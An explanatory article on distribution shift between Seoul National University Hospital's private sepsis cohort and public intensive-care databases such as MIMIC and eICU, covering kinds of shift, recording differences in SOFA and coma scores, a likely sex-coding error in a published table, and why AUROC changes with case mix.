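# Distribution Shift Between a Hospital's Own Patients and Public Intensive-Care Databases

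## Public databases, private cohorts and the kinds of shift between them

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Staff monitor these patients around the clock, which produces a dense electronic record. Researchers use such records to build models that, for example, estimate a patient's chance of dying or suggest a drug dose. Most start from a few public databases of de-identified ICU records, which researchers anywhere can apply to use. Most of the work uses American databases.

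A hospital that wants to use a model built on a public database may have patients who are older, lighter or sicker than those in the database. Distribution shift is any difference in the joint distribution of patient features and outcomes between the source population (the patients whose data developers used to build the model) and the target population (the patients for whom clinicians will use it). The target hospital's records usually form a private cohort, which the hospital does not openly share. Seoul National University Hospital, for instance, has a private cohort of 599 patients with sepsis, which researchers have compared with two public databases from Boston.

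### What the databases contain

In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) sort what an ICU records into five groups. Demographics such as age, sex, weight and height stay fixed during a stay. Vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure come from continuous monitoring. Laboratory tests measure substances in the blood, such as creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys fail, and lactate, which often rises when the circulation fails. Treatments include drugs, fluids and mechanical ventilation. Administrative data cover the type of admission, the ward and the approximate year.

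Five databases come up repeatedly. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (2016) describes the older version, and *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer one. The eICU database pools data from units across the United States that used the same telehealth system. AmsterdamUMCdb and HiRID each come from one European university hospital. In *Systematic Review and Comparison of Publicly Available ICU Data Sets*, Sauer, Dam and colleagues (2022) ran the same queries on eICU, AmsterdamUMCdb, HiRID and MIMIC-IV, and the table takes its sizes for the first three from that paper.

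| Database | Place | Years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Boston, one hospital | 2001–2012 | over 40,000 patients |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | Boston, the same hospital | 2008–2022 | 65,366 ICU patients, 94,458 stays |
| eICU | United States, 208 hospitals | 2014–2015 | 139,367 patients, 200,859 admissions |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam, one centre | 2003–2016 | 20,109 patients, 23,106 admissions |
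| HiRID | Bern, one hospital | 2008–2016 | about 33,900 admissions |

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap in time, so a model trained on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV may be tested on some of the patients it was trained on. Londschien and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the 2001–2008 part of MIMIC-III, which the hospital recorded in an older computer system.

The databases also differ a good deal from one another, except in age. *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) reports a median age of 65 years in each of AmsterdamUMCdb, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV. Women accounted for about 45% of stays in the American databases and about 35% in the European ones. Treatment differs far more. In Sauer and colleagues' comparison, 83% of Amsterdam patients were on a ventilator and 69% received vasopressors, drugs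 that raise blood pressure, compared with 21% and 12% in eICU. ICU mortality ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 9.9% in Amsterdam.

Even these figures depend on which patients the analyst counts. Rockenschaub and colleagues report an ICU mortality of 15.8% for the same Amsterdam database, because they kept only the stays that qualified for a prediction made after 24 hours. About half of the stays qualified, and the rule presumably excluded many patients who recovered quickly from planned surgery.

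### Why so many models start there

Researchers can get access to MIMIC by taking a short course on human-subjects research and signing an agreement, and a public code repository provides ready-made queries for standard clinical concepts. Most other hospitals don't share their records. In *AmsterdamUMCdb*, Elbers (2026) attributes this to legislation and competition, and suspects that some hospitals also fear exposing poor practice.

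Most research using public intensive-care databases relies on MIMIC, whose patients come from one hospital in Boston. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, counted 1,307 clinical studies up to August 2022 that used these databases. Of these, 905 used MIMIC-III, 197 used MIMIC-IV, 196 used eICU, six used AmsterdamUMCdb and none used HiRID. At least nine in ten relied on a single database. Although most of the patients were American, 689 studies had a corresponding author in China, compared with 370 in the United States and ten in South Korea. Many researchers were therefore fitting models to patients from another continent, whether or not they meant to use the models at home.

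When the Amsterdam database opened in 2019, Dr Thoral, speaking for the project in a press release from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2019), warned that algorithms developed on American data might be inappropriate for Europe, since both the patients and the organisation of care may differ.

The choice of databases has widened since, though less in Asia than elsewhere. Jagesar, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is caring*, found seven public databases of adult ICU patients. Three of them, from Chicago, Salzburg and Zigong in China, were not on the older list. The Zigong database has only 2,583 patients, all with a suspected infection. A second Chinese hospital, in Zhejiang, has since opened its ICU records from 2012 to 2022. In May 2026, Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues released records of 30,599 adults from a Brazilian hospital, in *Medical Information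 Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)*. According to Elbers, the Amsterdam group is releasing a much larger version of its database in stages, with 78,000 admissions from 2003 to 2023.

For a Korean hospital, the natural comparison would be K-MIMIC, the *Korea Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care*. Elbers lists it as covering ten centres, but the project's own page offers only a subset of 3,738 stays prepared for a 2024 data competition. OneICU is a larger Asian database, with 152,269 stays from 12 hospitals between 2013 and 2025. The preprint *Standardized Multicenter Critical Care Database Integrating Minute-Level Vital Signs* presents it as a remedy for the scarcity of Asian data. For now, a developer who wants a large, general, adult database with a long record of use still ends up using MIMIC, whose data come from Boston.

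### Two kinds of model

A risk-prediction model outputs the probability of an event. For example, one of Rockenschaub and colleagues' models uses data from the first 24 hours of a stay to estimate the probability that the patient will die in the ICU, but it makes no recommendations.

A treatment policy recommends an action for the patient's current state. For example, it might use blood pressure, lactate and urine output to recommend a volume of fluid and a dose of vasopressor every four hours. Only 22 of the 1,307 studies in Kallout and colleagues' review used reinforcement learning, the usual way to learn a policy from sequences of states, actions and results.

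When a model moves to a new hospital, a treatment policy is harder to check than a risk prediction. The hospital can check a prediction by waiting to see whether the patient survives. Old records are less useful for checking a policy, because they show only what followed the doses that clinicians actually gave. If the policy recommends a dose that nobody at the hospital ever used, the records contain no outcome to compare it with.

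### Sepsis and the SOFA score

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. It has no single decisive test, so researchers working from records usually look for signs that clinicians suspected an infection (antibiotics, a blood culture) together with a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score.

SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys each from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst). The total is the sum of the six grades, so it ranges from 0 to 24. The brain grade comes from a coma scale that staff assess at the bedside, which causes problems.

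### Ranking patients and getting the numbers right

Most prediction studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not. For example, suppose a model gave risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who survived. Of the six pairs of one death and one survivor, the model orders five correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average. The median in Kallout and colleagues' review was 0.84.

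Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If 100 patients each receive a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the event. In the five-patient example, the risks add up to 2.1 expected deaths, close to the two that occurred. Halving every risk keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the expected deaths fall to 1.05. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would miss this error, which matters because clinicians act on thresholds such as "call the team above 30%".

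### Three ways for two hospitals to differ

Write x for everything the record contains about a patient and y for the outcome, for example death (1) or survival (0). The joint distribution factors as

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x).

Two hospitals can differ in their mix of patients, P(x), or in the risk of the outcome for a patient with given features, P(y | x).

Covariate shift is a difference in P(x) alone. For example, one hospital may admit more 80-year-olds than another, while an 80-year-old with a given blood pressure and lactate has the same chance of dying in both.

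Concept shift is a difference in P(y | x), meaning that patients with the same recorded features have different risks in different datasets. For example, Londschien and colleagues point out that clinicians give vasopressors to severely ill patients, so the drugs are associated with death in the records even though they raise blood pressure as intended, and that this association can shift with treatment policy. About one patient in eight received a vasopressor in eICU, compared with more than two in three in Amsterdam. Patients on vasopressors were therefore probably much sicker in eICU than in Amsterdam, and unless the other features capture all of that difference, patients with the same recorded features have different risks in the two databases.

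Label shift starts from the other factorisation, P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y). The outcome is more or less common, but patients with the same outcome look alike in both places. Imagine two units in which septic patients show the same fever, lactate and blood pressure, and so do the patients without sepsis, but one unit receives more septic patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues found sepsis in 4.2% of Amsterdam stays and 6.6% of Bern stays. If label shift were the only difference between the two, Bayes' rule would give the correction exactly:

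odds in Bern = odds in Amsterdam × (0.066/0.934) ÷ (0.042/0.958) ≈ odds in Amsterdam × 1.6.

Under label shift, a patient with a 10% risk by the Amsterdam figures would have a risk of about 15% in Bern, whereas under covariate shift the risk would be 10% in both cities. Label shift therefore changes P(y | x) too, so pure covariate shift and pure label shift are competing explanations of the difference between the same two hospitals. Real pairs of hospitals seldom fit any of the three kinds of shift neatly.

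### When the patients are the same and the records are not

All of these definitions take the recorded x as given, but two hospitals may record the same patient differently. Londschien and colleagues list differences in monitoring hardware and software, and in how often laboratory tests are done, among the sources of shift in ICU data. Sauer and colleagues found about 32 heart-rate readings per patient per hour in HiRID and about one in MIMIC-IV.

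The SOFA score is the hardest case. Sedation lowers a patient's coma score whatever the state of the brain. Some units record the score they observe under sedation, while others record the score the patient had before it. Suppose two hospitals admit identical groups of 100 patients, all with 6 SOFA points from the lungs, circulation and kidneys. Fifty have healthy brains but are deeply sedated, and 10% of them die. The other fifty are in a true coma, which adds 4 points, and 40% of them die.

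Hospital A records coma scores under sedation. All 100 of its patients have a SOFA score of 10, with 25% mortality. Hospital B records scores from before sedation. Fifty of its patients score 6, with 10% mortality, and fifty score 10, with 40% mortality.

The two hospitals have identical patients and give identical care, but an analyst who has only the two tables will conclude that hospital A has sicker patients (an average score of 10 against 8) and is better at keeping them alive (25% mortality against 40% at the same score). If z is the patient's true condition, then P(x) = Σ_z P(x | z) P(z). P(z) is the same in both hospitals, and only P(x | z), which describes how each hospital records data, differs. This difference in recording alone produces what looks like covariate shift and concept shift together. The overall mortality, 25% in both, is a hint of this, and comparing the six components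 one at a time would identify the one recorded differently.

Differences in severity scores between public databases may partly reflect how data are recorded. Sauer and colleagues report a median first-day SOFA score of 7 in Amsterdam and 2 in MIMIC-IV. Yet ICU mortality was much closer, at 9.9% in Amsterdam and 8.6% in MIMIC-IV, and hospital mortality was lower in Amsterdam, at 13.3% against 14.8%. Part of the SOFA gap is surely real, since Amsterdam admits mostly surgical patients and puts most of them on ventilators. Part of it is probably due to missing data. The OneICU preprint found data for the lung component in only 37.8% of MIMIC-IV stays, against 73.6% in OneICU. Analysts commonly count a missing component as zero, which lowers MIMIC-IV's scores for a reason unrelated to patients' lung function.

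Outcome data can have the same problem. The death table in MIMIC-BR has 46 rows for 30,599 patients, all of whom spent time in an ICU. That would imply a mortality of 0.15%, whereas the lowest ICU mortality among the older databases is 5.5%, in eICU. The table is almost certainly incomplete. An analyst who mistook this difference for label shift and applied the odds correction to an eICU model would cut most patients' predicted risks to about a fortieth of their correct values.

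## How far one hospital's patients lie from the public data

*MORE-CLEAR* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 599 sepsis patients from Seoul National University Hospital's intensive-care registry, covering April 2022 to March 2025, and on two much larger sepsis cohorts from Boston. It trains treatment policies on each dataset and tests them on the others. The paper's baseline table gives a short list of each cohort's average features, which is often the only information outsiders can see about a private cohort.

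The table below gives means, with standard deviations in brackets to show how widely patients vary around the mean. The coma score is the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully awake).

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,114 | 10,203 | 599 |
| Age, years | 64.1 (16.9) | 64.9 (16.3) | 66.6 (16.2) |
| Weight, kg | 83.3 (24.6) | 83.1 (25.0) | 57.2 (13.4) |
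| SOFA score | 5.4 (3.3) | 5.2 (2.8) | 6.4 (3.4) |
| Coma score | 12.5 (3.3) | 13.0 (3.3) | 9.9 (3.4) |
| Women, as printed | 56% | 58% | 37% |
| Deaths within 90 days | 22% | 26% | 24% |

### Putting the rows on one scale

A gap of 26 kg and a gap of one SOFA point can't be compared directly. The standardised mean difference solves this by dividing the gap between two averages by a typical standard deviation:

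d = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two means and s₁ and s₂ the two standard deviations. For a yes/no feature with share p, the variance s² is p(1 − p). Take weight in MIMIC-III and Seoul. The gap is 83.29 − 57.16 = 26.13 kg. The variances are 24.63² = 606.6 and 13.40² = 179.6, their average is 393.1, and its square root is 19.8 kg. So d = 26.13/19.8 = 1.32.

| Difference from Seoul | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
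|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| Coma score | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| SOFA score | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Age | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Deaths within 90 days | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A common rule of thumb is that values below 0.1 are negligible. By that standard, the two Boston cohorts are nearly interchangeable, because the largest difference between them in these five rows is 0.14, for the coma score.

A significance test would be a poor measure of how far apart two cohorts are, because its result depends on the number of patients as well as on the gap. Mean age differs by 0.7 years between the two Boston cohorts and by 1.7 years between MIMIC-IV and Seoul. But the smaller gap is 3.2 times its standard error and the larger gap only 2.5 times, because Seoul has so few patients.

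### Why weight dominates

The average Seoul patient weighs almost a third less than the average Boston patient in MIMIC-III. If weights followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Boston patient would be heavier than a randomly chosen Seoul patient about 82 times in 100. Seoul patients are also two and a half years older on average, but ages vary so much within each hospital that, by the same calculation, the Seoul patient would be older only 54 times in 100.

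Seoul's standard deviation for weight is also about half of Boston's, which makes the denominator of d smaller. Dividing by Boston's standard deviation alone would give 1.06, and dividing by Seoul's alone would give 1.95. Some analysts weight the two variances by cohort size, which here gives 1.08. Weight ranks first under all of these choices, but readers comparing values of d across papers should check which denominator each paper used.

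If weights follow a bell curve, about 14% of the MIMIC-III cohort in Boston, some 1,600 people, weigh less than the Seoul average. The real number is probably somewhat lower because weights usually have a long upper tail, but it may still exceed the size of the whole Seoul cohort. The table doesn't show whether these lighter Boston patients resemble Seoul's patients in other ways, because it lists each feature separately. Two cohorts could match on every row and still differ in how age, weight and illness combine.

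### Sicker patients, or a different coma score?

The Seoul patients look sicker, with an average SOFA score one point higher than in MIMIC-III. Most of that difference probably comes from the coma score.

Lim and colleagues adapted public code written for earlier research on sepsis treatment. A Python version of that code for MIMIC-III, Subramanian and Killian's *sepsis_cohort.py*, assigns no SOFA points for a coma score of 15, one for 13 or 14, two for 10 to 12, three for 6 to 9, and four for 5 or less. The twelve steps from 15 down to 3 therefore cover four SOFA points, or about three steps per point. Seoul's average coma score is 2.6 below that of MIMIC-III, which accounts for roughly 0.9 of the 1.0-point SOFA gap. This estimate is rough because SOFA points increase in jumps, but it suggests that the lungs, blood, liver, circulation and kidneys, taken together, were in much the same state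 in both cohorts.

The low coma scores in Seoul could mean that the hospital treats more patients with damaged or failing brains, or that its staff sedate more patients or score sedated patients without adjusting for sedation. Breathing tubes also lower the score. A patient who can't speak gets the minimum on the verbal part of the scale, so a fully awake patient with a tube scores 11 instead of 15. Lim and colleagues left mechanical ventilation out of their variables and baseline table, so readers can't check how many patients in each cohort had a tube.

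Where a coma score is missing, the public code (*sepsis_cohort.py*) estimates it from a sedation scale, giving 6 to a deeply sedated patient and 3 to one whom staff can't rouse. Some of the Boston "comas" may therefore be sedation as well, and the two hospitals' scores could reflect sedation and brain dysfunction in different proportions.

Mortality among the 599 Seoul patients was 24% (margin of error about ±3.4 percentage points), between the rates of the two Boston cohorts. This similarity doesn't show whether the Seoul patients were sicker. They may have been equally ill, with lower coma scores because of sedation, or they may have been sicker but received better care.

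Seoul's standard deviation is 3.35 for both the SOFA score and the coma score. This may be a coincidence, since most of the Boston values are also close to 3.3, or someone may have copied a number into the wrong cell. Even if the true standard deviation of Seoul's coma scores were 4.5, d would only fall from 0.78 to 0.66, and the coma score would still rank second.

### The sex row

The sex row has a more serious problem. It gives 56% women in MIMIC-III and 58% in MIMIC-IV, but other studies of the same databases report about 44%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) selected 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 44.0% were women (43.6% of those who survived and 47.0% of those who died). *Early predicting 30-day mortality in sepsis in MIMIC-III* used a smaller cohort of 2,874 patients, 44.3% of them women. For MIMIC-IV as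 a whole, Rockenschaub and colleagues report women in 44% of stays. The printed 56% equals 100% minus 44%, so it looks very much like the share of men.

The reported difference in sex ratio between the cohorts is hard to believe. If Lim and colleagues' 11,114 patients were a subset of the 17,898 that Raghu and colleagues selected, the selection would have had to discard about half of the men and only a fifth of the women to end up with 56% women. Nothing in the published criteria would do that. The mean ages, however, agree well, at 64.2 for Raghu and colleagues' survivors and non-survivors combined and 64.1 for Lim and colleagues' patients.

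Such a mistake could have come from how the public code encodes sex. The extraction step stores men as 1 and women as 2, and *sepsis_cohort.py* then subtracts 1, so men become 0 and women 1. Many datasets use the opposite convention. An analyst who took 1 to mean "male" would read an average of 0.44 as 44% men and report 56% women. This explanation is a guess, but the mismatch is clear.

If the same misreading affected all three columns, 63% of the Seoul cohort are women. If the hospital's own records used the convention the analyst expected, the correct figure is 37% and only the Boston columns are wrong.

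| Reading | Women in MIMIC-III | Women in Seoul | Seoul compared with MIMIC-III | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row correct as printed | 56% | 37% | 19 points fewer women | 0.39 |
| All columns inverted | 44% | 63% | 19 points more women | 0.39 |
| Only the Boston columns inverted | 44% | 37% | 7 points fewer women | 0.14 |

The last reading is the most plausible, because women are a minority in every other intensive-care cohort mentioned so far and a 63% share would be far higher. The Seoul patients' remarkably low weight is some evidence against it, since women weigh less than men on average. But sex can explain only a little of the weight difference. If men outweighed women by 15 kg, a 19-point difference in the share of women would move the average by about 3 kg, and the gap to Boston is 26 kg.

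The ranking of the differences depends on how the sex figures are read. As printed, sex ranks third, ahead of SOFA. If only the Boston columns are inverted, it drops to about the level of age. The wrong reading would also mislead anyone who used the table to reweight the Boston patients to resemble Seoul's. To match Seoul's 37% women, each Boston woman's weight is multiplied by 0.66 if 56% of the Boston patients are women, and by 0.84 if 44% are.

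The mistake, if it is one, may also be in the underlying data and not only in the table. If sex was coded one way for Boston and the other way for Seoul, a model trained on one and applied to the other would treat men as women. The paper doesn't make clear whether sex was among the model's inputs. It starts with 47 variables and names four that the researchers dropped, which leaves 43, but it reports using 42.

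Anyone with access to MIMIC can rerun the public code and resolve questions about the Boston columns in about an afternoon. The Seoul column is harder to check because the hospital releases its data only on request. In such comparisons, outsiders can often check the public data against other papers but must trust one team's account of the local patients, which is the part the hospital most needs to get right. A hospital preparing such a table should print the coding of each yes/no variable beside it, and compare the public columns with published figures before drawing conclusions from any column.

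### Other hospitals, smaller gaps

Patients at a military hospital in Beijing, like those in Seoul, weighed much less than American patients. *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction of Mortality in Elderly Patients* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) compared the hospital's surgical intensive care unit with MIMIC-III and eICU. It included only patients aged 65 or over with more than one failing organ, which left 439 in Beijing, 15,804 in MIMIC-III and 34,201 in eICU. The median weight was 65 kg in Beijing, 77.2 kg in MIMIC-III and 77.3 kg in eICU. Three quarters of the MIMIC-III patients weighed at least as much as the median Beijing patient.

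The paper reports quartiles instead of standard deviations. Dividing the distance between the quartiles by 1.35 gives a rough standard deviation, which puts d for weight at about 0.8, well below Seoul's 1.32. The Beijing patients had a median height of 165 cm, against 168 cm in MIMIC-III. At equal body mass index (weight divided by height squared), that difference explains only about 2.5 kg of the 12 kg gap in weight. The rest comes from the difference in body mass index, which had a median of 24 in Beijing and 28 in MIMIC-III.

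Body weight also differs between Seoul and Beijing by about 8 kg, or roughly 0.65 on the same scale, which is half the difference between Seoul and Boston. A developer who used Beijing data to correct for "Asian" body weight would still have a large error in Seoul, though part of the gap between the two cities may reflect the kinds of patient each study admitted.

Rockenschaub and colleagues found that the proportions of men and women differed by about ten percentage points between the American and European databases. This corresponds to a d of about 0.2, which is small compared with the weight gaps but larger than the most likely d for sex in Seoul.

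### Which differences come from the inclusion rules

The rules used to select a cohort from a hospital's records can create or hide differences between cohorts. Three studies of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III include 2,874, 11,114 and 17,898 people. *sepsis_cohort.py* includes a warning that its cohort size depends on the version of MIMIC-III, and a correction to the original code keeps only the first intensive-care stay of each hospital admission.

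The share of women in the European databases shows how a rule, or the kind of unit that contributes data, can affect a database's patient mix. About 72% of Amsterdam's stays with a known type were surgical, while 65% of MIMIC-IV's were medical. As a hypothetical example, if women made up 32% of surgical patients and 46% of medical patients in both places, Amsterdam would have about 36% women and MIMIC-IV about 41%, a gap of five points. The actual gap is nine points, 35% against 44%. Comparing only the surgical patients in each database would show how much of that gap remains.

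Age limits have a similar effect. Women made up 46% of all eICU stays in Rockenschaub and colleagues' data, and 48.6% of the older patients with organ failure whom Liu and colleagues took from the same database. An age limit can also inflate a standardized difference (d) by narrowing the spread of ages. Liu and colleagues' median Beijing patient was four years younger than their median MIMIC-III patient. All their patients were 65 or over, so ages varied little, and the four-year gap gives a d of about 0.46. The same gap would give 0.24 in the Seoul comparison, which included adults of any age.

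The public code for identifying sepsis counts a patient as infected if the culture came within 24 hours after the antibiotics, or the antibiotics within 72 hours after the culture. It measures the required two-point rise in SOFA from an assumed starting score of zero. A patient with long-standing kidney failure who receives antibiotics and a routine culture can therefore enter the cohort without having sepsis. A hospital that takes cultures readily, or has many patients with chronic disease, will collect more such cases under the same rules. *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb*, which publishes code for applying the current definition of sepsis to the Amsterdam records, notes that data structures differ with the software vendor and the database builders' choices. The same definition therefore needs new code at each hospital, and that code can give different results.

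Other rules in the public code exclude patients who died while data collection was still under way, and those whose vasopressors stopped shortly before death, since doctors had probably withdrawn treatment. Lim and colleagues say they followed the criteria of the earlier research. Such exclusions can hide a difference in mortality. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 sepsis patients. At the first, 10 die in the opening days and 20 later, and at the second, 2 die early and 22 later, so mortality is 30% and 24%. Without the early deaths, it is 20 of 90 and 22 of 98, or about 22% at both. The similar mortality in Seoul and Boston could hide such a difference.

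The Seoul registry may not represent all of the hospital's sepsis patients. It supplied 599 sepsis patients over three years, about 200 a year, from a large university hospital. If staff enrolled patients selectively, or if only some wards took part, the averages describe only the enrolled patients. MIMIC-III also ends in 2012, while the Seoul data begin in 2022, so part of the difference between Boston and Seoul may come from changes in sepsis care between the two periods.

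The difference in weight is the least affected by these doubts. The published rules don't select patients by weight, except for a filter that discards recorded values above 300 kg. Lim and colleagues found the gap when they compared both Boston cohorts with Seoul, and Liu and colleagues found a smaller one when they applied quite different rules to Beijing, Boston and the eICU hospitals. The difference in coma scores is far more doubtful, because sedation practice, breathing tubes and the rules for filling in missing values can all change the score. Comparing only patients without a breathing tube, or recalculating SOFA without the brain component in all three cohorts, would help show whether Seoul's patients really are sicker.

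## Why a different patient mix changes performance even when the model is correct

Suppose a mortality model built in Boston has an AUROC of 0.80 there and 0.74 in Seoul. The relations the model learned, such as the one between lactate and death, may not hold in Seoul, or they may all hold and the Seoul patients may be harder to rank by risk. Changing the coefficients helps only if the learned relations don't hold there, so the hospital needs to know which explanation applies.

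### A correct model with a lower score

A logistic model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results to get the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the patient's risk. Suppose the coefficients are exactly right at two hospitals, the event is rare, and the log-odds of each hospital's patients follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s.

For a rare event the risk is almost equal to the odds, so a patient with log-odds L has the event with a probability of about e^L. Multiplying a bell curve by e^L gives another bell curve of the same width, moved up by s². The patients who have the event therefore centre on m + s², and the others, who are nearly everyone, centre on m. Now pick one patient at random from each group. The difference between their log-odds has a mean of s² and a standard deviation of s√2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

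AUROC ≈ Φ(s²/(s√2)) = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The formula gives an AUROC of Φ(0.85), or about 0.80, at a hospital with s = 1.2, and Φ(0.64), or about 0.74, at one with s = 0.9. If the middle patient has a risk of 2% at both, then 95% of patients have risks between 0.2% and 18% at the first hospital, and between 0.3% and 11% at the second. A predicted risk of 10% means a true risk of 10% at both, but the second has a lower AUROC because it has fewer patients at the extremes, who are the easiest to rank. A unit that turns away mild cases, or admits only one diagnosis, could have this narrow a spread. The formula doesn't depend on the mean m, so patients who are sicker on average but equally varied give the same AUROC, as long as the event stays rare.

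Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived this formula by assuming bell curves of equal width among patients with and without the event. In their simulations it was very accurate up to an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. They also tried it on 9,298 people treated for a heart attack in Ontario hospitals. For a model with 33 features, the formula gave 0.855 and the true value was 0.853. For age alone, it gave 0.790 and the true value was 0.759, probably because ages follow a bell curve less closely than a sum of many features does.

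The Brier score depends on the patient mix too. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. With a correct model, a patient with risk p adds p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.05 at a risk of 5% and 0.21 at a risk of 30%. A hospital with sicker patients can therefore get a worse Brier score from a correct model. The model will still be calibrated in any mix of patients, because it gives every patient the right risk.

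### A stable score that hides a poor model

Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a sepsis model on eICU, where its AUROC was 0.749, and then tested it on MIMIC-IV, where it was 0.769. Anyone who saw only these two numbers would conclude that the model transferred well. But a model that the team trained on MIMIC-IV itself reached 0.824 there. Sepsis was easier to predict in MIMIC-IV than in eICU, and the imported model captured only about a quarter of the available gain. (The paper's results section gives 0.741 and 0.816 for the two models at home, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.)

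Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, reproduced the effect of patient mix in a simulation. Each simulated patient had one feature, x. In the development population, x had a standard deviation of 1 and a true coefficient of 3. In the new population, the standard deviation was 1.5 and the true coefficient was 2. The true log-odds had the same spread in both populations (1 × 3 = 1.5 × 2), so the wider patient mix exactly offset the weaker relation between x and the outcome, and the AUROC was 0.92 in both.

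The model still used the old coefficient. For a patient with x = −1, it predicted a risk of 5% when the true risk was 12%, and for a patient with x = 1, it predicted 95% when the true risk was 88%.

Errors that the AUROC does not capture can matter a great deal in intensive care. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a January 2025 review, describes a 2019 competition to predict sepsis. At a new hospital, the models' AUROC generally fell only mildly, but on a custom score for timely predictions they did worse than if they had made no predictions at all.

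### The locally trained comparison model

Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend that researchers who test an imported model also train one on the new hospital's own data, if the sample is large enough, and report both scores. The local model should use the same features and method, and researchers should test both models on patients that neither was trained on. If the local model does much better, the imported one has learned something that doesn't fit the new hospital. If both score equally low, the patients are probably hard to rank with those features.

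The local model's performance is an upper limit only if there are enough patients to train it. In *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, a simulation study from 2017, no imported model beat the locally developed one. But the researchers scored each local model on the same sample they had used to build it, which gave it part of that advantage. By contrast, in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, a simulation study from August 2026, the model trained only on local data had the worst median Brier score of all the methods under a mild change of case mix, and the widest interval around it.

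The Seoul cohort has 599 patients and 24% mortality, or about 144 deaths. A local mortality model with the 42 variables that Lim and colleagues used would have between three and four deaths per variable, while a common rule of thumb asks for at least ten. Such a model might well do worse than an imported one with wrong coefficients. A hospital of this size can therefore take it seriously if the local model clearly performs better, but should conclude little if the local model performs the same or worse.

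### Benchmarks that need few local patients

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values for separating the effect of case mix from that of wrong coefficients. One of them is the model-based AUROC, which is the AUROC that the model would have among the new hospital's patients if all its predictions were right. An analyst calculates it by simulation:

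1. Apply the model to every patient at the new hospital to get a predicted risk.
2. Draw a made-up outcome for each patient, using the predicted risk as the probability of the event.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the predictions against the made-up outcomes.
4. Repeat the last two steps at least 100 times and average the results.

The model-based AUROC is calculated without the real outcomes. Any difference between it and the AUROC at home therefore comes from the mix of patients, while a difference between it and the observed AUROC indicates that the predictions are wrong. Re-estimating the same model's coefficients on the new patients gives a companion benchmark, the refitted AUROC, which is a simple version of the comparison with a locally trained model.

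In Nieboer and colleagues' simulation with the wrong coefficient, the observed AUROC was 0.92 and the model-based AUROC was 0.96, so the error was detectable from the gap between them. It was not detectable from the refitted AUROC, because the model had only one feature and a new coefficient leaves the patients in the same order. In another scenario, the coefficient was right but the new patients varied less. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and so did the model-based AUROC in the largest samples.

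Nieboer and colleagues also applied the benchmarks to real patients with brain injuries. Using data from one trial, they built a model that predicts death within six months from age, movement response and pupil reactions, and then tested it in 14 other studies. The table lists four of the 14, under the studies' own abbreviations, to show how the same kind of number can come about in different ways.

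| Study | Spread of log-odds (s) | Observed AUROC | Model-based AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development trial | 0.80 | 0.71 | – | – |
| SLIN | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT I | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| HIT II | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The fall in AUROC in SLIN is almost entirely due to case mix, and refitting the model would not raise it. In HIT I the AUROC went up slightly, but the patients there were so varied that a correct model would have reached 0.77. In HIT II refitting closes only half of the gap to the benchmark, so the three features seem to predict death less well there whatever their coefficients. In APOE the model did much better than its own predictions implied, so the features were more strongly related to death than in the development trial. The model-based AUROC is therefore not an upper limit. Φ(s/√2)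 is within 0.02 of the model-based AUROC in all four studies, although death after a serious brain injury isn't rare.

A single significance test can't replace these comparisons. Nieboer and colleagues examined a test that repeatedly shuffles patients between the two populations, refits the model and checks whether the observed AUROC is unusually low. It was significant in only 1–3% of simulated samples when the coefficient was wrong, but in 18–39% when the coefficient was right and the patient mix had narrowed.

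### Measuring the difference in case mix first

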